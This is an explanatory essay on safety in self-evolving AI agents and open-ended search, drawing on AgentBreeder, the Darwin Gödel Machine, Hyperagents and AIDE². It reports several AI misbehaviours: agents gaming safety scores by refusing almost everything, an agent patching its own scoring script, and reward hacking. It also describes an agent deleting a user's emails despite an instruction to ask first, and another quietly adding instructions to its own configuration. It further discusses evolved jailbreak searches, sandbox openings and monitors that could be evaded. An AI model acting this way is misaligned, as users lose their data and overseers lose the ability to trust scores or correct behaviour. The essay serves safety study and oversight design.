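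The measured success of an attack depends on the judge. In one of Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, two classifiers counted 66 and eight successful attacks in the same set of prompts. In their cybersecurity test, an automatic evaluation rated every attack successful, while human experts accepted 80% to 94% of them as successful. A search makes such errors worse, because a prompt can win a cell and stay there when the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply, just as a prompt that scored well by chance can.

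*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used a small model to judge attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. A larger model agreed with only 34 of the small model's 46 "harmful" labels. The first version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Requiring the reply to be harmful as well cut the success rates by half to two-thirds.

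Mitra's results also show weaknesses moving from one category to another. The share of archived attacks that worked rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% on Gemma 4. The success rate for cybercrime attacks fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 17% on Gemma 2 to 80% on Gemma 3, then fell only to 53% on Gemma 4. These findings are tentative because there were only three searches per model and the models also differ in size and design.

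Here too, a developer who tests a new model only with old attacks will underestimate how vulnerable it is. Prompts evolved on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, about a fifth of the rate that a new search achieved.

These methods work equally well for an attacker, who can run the search on an open model and use the resulting prompts on other models. Prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues evolved on Llama 3 8B succeeded against GPT-4o, a closed model, up to 66% of the time with four tries. Munshi and colleagues published their maps but held back the prompts, which makes misuse harder but doesn't stop anyone from repeating the search. Finding a variety of weaknesses probably helps the developer more than an attacker, because the developer has to fix all of them and an attacker needs only one.

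### Can safety be part of the score?

Red teaming tests a finished model, but misevolution can begin while an agent is changing itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark each new agent takes before it edits the next one.

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) scores safety directly, as the share of replies to harmful prompts that are safe. It evolves harnesses in which several copies of a model work together, starting from seven hand-written designs. It groups harnesses with similar code and, within each group, keeps those that no other member beats on both ability and safety. A meta agent mutates or combines these to make ten new harnesses in each of 20 generations.

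The table compares results on held-out questions between the evolved agent that had the best overall balance in each run and the best starting design for each measure.

| Ability test used in the search | Ability: start, evolved | Safety: start, evolved | Helpfulness: start, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 78.0, 62.0 | 40.8, 86.0 | 87.2, 83.6 |
| Many subjects mixed | 81.6, 84.0 | 40.8, 84.4 | 87.2, 76.0 |
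| Graduate-level science | 32.4, 36.8 | 40.8, 49.2 | 87.2, 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% relative to the starting score. In percentage points, the gains were about 45, 44 and 8. They also conclude that ability held steady or improved, but the agent from the reading run scored 16 points lower than the best starting design. The same run produced another agent that scored 79.0 on reading and 46.4 on safety, so the search mostly offers a trade-off between ability and safety.

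Some agents exploited the safety score. One scored 95.2% on safety by refusing almost anything outside its subject, but its helpfulness fell to 49.6%. Rosser and Foerster caught this only because they measured helpfulness separately. They excluded such agents when choosing the best.

They also ran the search with the safety score reversed, to model a designer who accidentally rewards the wrong thing. The most harmful evolved agent gave unsafe replies 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting design, a difference within the margin of error. Safety rose slightly in a third version that scored only ability. In AFlow, by contrast, selecting for ability alone sharply reduced refusals, so a search that ignores safety doesn't always erode it.

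A safety score can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite programs that check a user's permissions, to make the programs more efficient. Some of the new programs reused an earlier permission check. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that a permission could lapse without the program detecting it.

The researchers ran 48 searches using selection code from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the search kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive also contained a correct program. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and let the search continue, all 48 searches ended with a correct program. The tests also required each program to complete the tasks users were allowed to do, so a program that refused everything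 would fail. On new combinations of events that the search had never used, three of the 48 programs still allowed something they should have blocked.

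## What safeguards can hold while the search stays open-ended?

Retesting stored programs helps when someone knows what to test for, but people use open-ended search to find things they didn't foresee. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that this sets creativity against control. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. People turn to open-ended search when they can't specify the solution or the route to it, so its most valuable results are ones nobody predicted.
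2. The designer influences those results only indirectly, by setting the incentives and the environment.
3. Small changes in these starting conditions can have large effects later, which makes the results hard to predict.
4. To be confident that the results will be safe, the designer has to either predict them or limit what the search can produce.
5. Limits strict enough to exclude dangerous results will probably exclude valuable ones too.

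Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how far anyone can resolve this conflict, and they make few firm recommendations.

Biological evolution is their main example of indirect influence. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, and humans then invented birth control. Much of what people value, such as love and justice, depends on not putting reproduction first. A product that departs from its original incentives can therefore be a success. Most safety research, by contrast, tries to keep an AI's aims the same as its designer's.

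The evidence is mixed on how well people can predict the results of an open-ended process. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. But breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so people can steer one trait without understanding the whole system. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring predictability by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how much the results differ.

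Searches that use language models may find more predictable improvements than this argument implies. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch developed much the same file-editing tools, although one used scores and the other didn't. When Srikanth and colleagues tested two of AIDE²'s evolved agents on weather forecasting, both made the same kind of change to the forecasting code in every run. This doesn't mean that the searches' faults are equally predictable.

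Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the downside of limits with two imagined societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and restricts what they share, which probably slows progress. A designer can limit some parts of a search and leave others free, an option this comparison omits because it treats control as a single quantity.

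### Can the products stay free inside fixed bounds?

One reply to the argument is that a designer can limit the environment and the scoring without limiting what the search produces. For example, a coding agent in a closed environment can write any program but can't delete someone's files, and nobody has to predict what it will write.

A closed environment can contain harm done during the search, but people run these searches to use what they produce. Once someone puts an evolved agent to work outside, the environment no longer protects anyone from the agent's hidden flaws. Scoring also limits what the search produces, because it affects which candidates survive and reproduce. Loose scoring lets harmful candidates through, but strict scoring may remove unusual candidates that could have been stepping stones to later discoveries.

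Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test of how much control is possible, called selective discovery. The experimenter gives MAP-Elites a list of cells to fill and a list of cells to avoid. The search succeeds if it finds good candidates for the first list without ever producing a high-scoring one for the second. Success would show that a search can avoid known dangers without giving up its variety, but the list to avoid can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

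Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a safety approval can go out of date. They define the risk of a future artifact A, as judged at time t, as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm the artifact would do and M_t is what the observer has learned so far. The artifact is acceptable if this expected harm is no higher than a threshold ε. One artifact can meet that condition while a later one from the same system exceeds it, so approving a system's present output doesn't cover its future output.

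The novelty of later artifacts is a good reason to repeat safety tests, but it doesn't by itself make those artifacts dangerous. A system could produce surprising chess problems forever without harming anyone. Artifacts must be learnable for a search to count as open-ended, so oversight can improve during the search, although it may not do so fast enough.

Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They point to OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its users had shared more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry that held them. This example shows that safety lagged behind growth, but not that it had to. A developer who has neglected an easy safeguard can add it without losing speed or novelty, so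 the trade-off becomes strict only once no such improvements remain.

Their practical advice is milder than the trade-off suggests. They would allow freer exploration in art and games, and restrict it more in fields such as medicine and robotics until oversight is adequate.

Hughes and colleagues see less conflict between safety and open-endedness. Under their definition, a system whose output people can no longer understand is no longer learnable for them, and therefore no longer open-ended for them. They treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements for any system worth building, and want such systems to alert people to unexpected results that may be important. This makes safety part of the design from the start. But a system that people no longer understand might still be profitable, and its owner could keep running it even if it doesn't meet the definition.

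Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 argument, has also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Those papers argue for going ahead, with care, because automating AI research could bring its benefits sooner, small and confined experiments carry little risk, and self-improvement could also be used to make agents safer. Zhang and colleagues write that they are confident their own work was never unsafe, but scaled-up versions could be.

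That confidence rests partly on the limits of the models of the time, so it weakens as models improve. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that today's safeguards may become strained or unworkable as self-improving systems grow more capable. The argument supports studying these systems while they are still weak, but it doesn't include a test for when to stop.

### Which parts can each system edit?

Developers already limit some parts of a search and leave others free. The table shows which parts four systems can edit. "Meta agent" here means whatever proposes and makes the changes.

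| Part | Promptbreeder | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | Has none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta agent | Partly: the mutation-prompts, but not the operators that use them | Partly: the agent that makes each edit, but not the instructions for proposing it | Yes | Not in the main run |
| Parent selection | No | No | No, except in one test | No |
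| Evaluator | No | Unclear | No | No, but one agent patched a scoring script |
| Weights | No | No | No | No |

The evaluator entry for the Darwin Gödel Machine is unclear because the paper's ethics statement lists "evaluation harnesses" among the things the system could modify, while the method description mentions only the agent's own code. In AIDE², an agent can rewrite how it chooses which solution to develop within a task, but not how the outer loop chooses between agents.

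All four systems keep the weights fixed, and none lets the search freely rewrite its own evaluator. *Hyperagents* gives three reasons for such limits: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. Zhang and colleagues left training out of the Darwin Gödel Machine for another reason, the amount of computing it needs, and they expect that evolving the rules of the search could take exponentially more.

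Hyperagents also reports a preliminary test in which the system could edit how it chose parents. The system started by choosing parents at random, and from then on the newest agent's code chose them. The score, averaged over the paper review and robot reward tasks, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the formula people had written. Each version ran five times, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

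In every run, the system soon wrote a version of a well-known selection rule that adds a bonus for agents with few children:

score + w · √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children so far, and w scales the bonus. When N is 50, the bonus before multiplying by w is 1.98 for an agent with no children and 0.63 for an agent with nine.

Keeping parent selection under human control did not measurably reduce performance in this test, which supports fixing some parts of the system and letting the search change others. However, an agent that chooses which agents reproduce could favour its own descendants, and the experiment measured only performance, so it didn't check for this.

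### What each safeguard can do

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can affect while the search runs. Hyperagents ran in containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time and memory, and no general internet access. Zhang and colleagues used similar isolation and found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. Their finding is weak evidence that the sandbox would stop an agent that tried to escape, because nothing in the experiments rewarded escape.

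A sandbox can have openings, too. The hyperagents could install common software packages from a mirror, which helps with programming but lets in outside code. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, as the agent that removed the tool-call markers showed.

An incident with OpenClaw shows why a limit should be built into the environment instead of written in a prompt. Sheth and colleagues describe how an agent began deleting a user's emails despite an instruction to ask first. The harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long context, and the user couldn't stop the agent remotely. If the email account itself had required confirmation, the limit wouldn't have depended on the instruction staying in the agent's context.

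**Hidden tests** make it harder for an agent to raise its score without doing the task properly. For paper review, Hyperagents used 100 papers for feedback, another 100 for choosing parents, and a final 100 that neither the task agent nor the meta agent could see. According to Hyperagents, hiding the final set prevents direct leaks from it but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score.

AIDE² also selects agents on hidden data, and its measured rate of reward hacking fell. There was no matching run on visible data, so it is unclear how much the hidden data contributed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, hiding the checking code made objective hacking less frequent but did not eliminate it.

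Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. AIDE²'s outer-loop agent saw each version's private grade before proposing the next, and the same hidden data was used to judge all 99 rewrites. A long search can gradually overfit to such data even if no agent ever reads it. Developers therefore need additional tests outside the search, and need to replace those tests once they start using the results to choose agents.

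**Fixed evaluator.** If an agent could change how it is scored, it could raise its score by lowering the standard. A fixed evaluator prevents this, but any mistakes in it also stay. When AIDE²'s final agent patched the faulty scoring script, it described the change as "a narrow, low-risk intervention". The repair was sensible, but an agent weakening a test could describe its edit in the same words. It would be safer for agents to report such faults and for people to fix them.

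The evaluator is also where control and creativity conflict most clearly. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and the paper suggests that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be part of the reason. It proposes letting the tasks, the evaluator and the search strategy evolve too. That might keep the search open-ended, but it would remove the fixed standard that shows whether the agents are really improving.

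One compromise is to let the search propose new tests, have people decide which to adopt, and then retest the whole archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest another partial safeguard, a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that agents can't modify. Nobody has shown that this would work in a long open-ended search.

**A record of every agent's ancestry and code changes** helps people trace faults such as the removed markers. It also leaves them less code to review, because they can concentrate on the ancestors of the agent they intend to use. In AIDE²'s main run, that meant seven accepted rewrites instead of 99.

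Even a complete record of changes doesn't always show what effect each one had. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of the seven rewrites reduced reward hacking, and they describe the evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret. Testing every combination of the seven rewrites would take 128 agents, and some combinations might not run.

If a harmful change has already spread, developers can roll back to an earlier version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes this possible, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of whether rolling back removes a fault completely. In their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues explain that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because one success is enough to prove that an attack works, while a recovery has to cover every place where the harmful influence could become active again.

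Suppose agent 12 introduces a flaw. Deleting agent 12 leaves the flaw in its children. Deleting all its descendants as well may still not be enough if agents in other branches have read its logs and copied the idea, or if it wrote advice to a shared memory. The experiments with poisoned benchmarks showed that further evolution doesn't reliably remove the flaw. Rolling back the agents also can't undo what they did outside the sandbox, such as deleting emails.

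Human reviewers can notice problems that no test was designed to catch. They can also guide the search by choosing which candidates reproduce, as animal breeders do. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, but it remains untested whether such choices would also make the search's products safer.

The difficulty is the amount of work a human reviewer would have to do. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days, about one every two hours, and accepted one every 27 hours on average. A person could read the accepted rewrites at that pace. If the same search ran 100 times faster, it would accept one about every 16 minutes, day and night. Even slow changes can escape notice if nobody is looking. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed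 the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

One suggested safeguard is to have cheap automatic monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to people. If 20 of 1,000 edits were bad, a monitor as accurate as the language model that audited harness edits for tampering would flag about 15 of them, along with 62 harmless ones. People would have to read about 77 edits instead of 1,000, but about five bad edits would get through.

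A monitor could perform worse in a search where passing it affects survival, because selection would then favour any bad edits it misses. People would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged edits to estimate how many bad ones the monitor misses.

Sheth and colleagues also propose limiting how much an artifact can change in one step. This would make each edit easier to review, but many small edits can still add up to a large change, so reviewers would need to compare the current agent with the original as well as with its parent. If people can't keep up even with these aids, the remaining option is to slow or pause the search until they can.

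### Do rules for models cover the harness?

AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any AI feedback that helps improve a model, while others count only an AI that improves itself without human involvement. A rule that used the term without defining it could apply to ordinary coding assistance or to almost nothing that exists today.

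In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. This figure measures how much work people have handed over. It doesn't show whether people could still detect and reverse a harmful change, or whether each version of Claude is better than the last at improving its successor, which would take a swap test to establish.

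The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. It also said that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Elon Musk had said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models.

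Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. A rule that required safety tests only when a developer trains a new model would not cover every large gain in capability, because a search can make an agent much more capable without changing its model. For example, the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved more than tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score with the same weights. AIDE²'s research agents also improved while running on one unchanged model.

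Testing each model with the best available harness would help, but a search could find a better harness the following month. Someone other than the model's developer may also run the search. The code for Hyperagents is public, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, which a small company could afford. A rule that applied only to the model's developer could miss an agent that a customer evolved.

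Rules for models still matter because a harness can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, as the results of Meta Agent Search suggested. But nobody can predict how much a better harness could improve a given model's performance.

A rule could instead apply to the whole agent and require new safety tests after a set number of edits or whenever the agent's score on a fixed set of tasks rises by a set amount. The rule needs the edit count as well as the score because an agent can become less cautious without scoring any higher.
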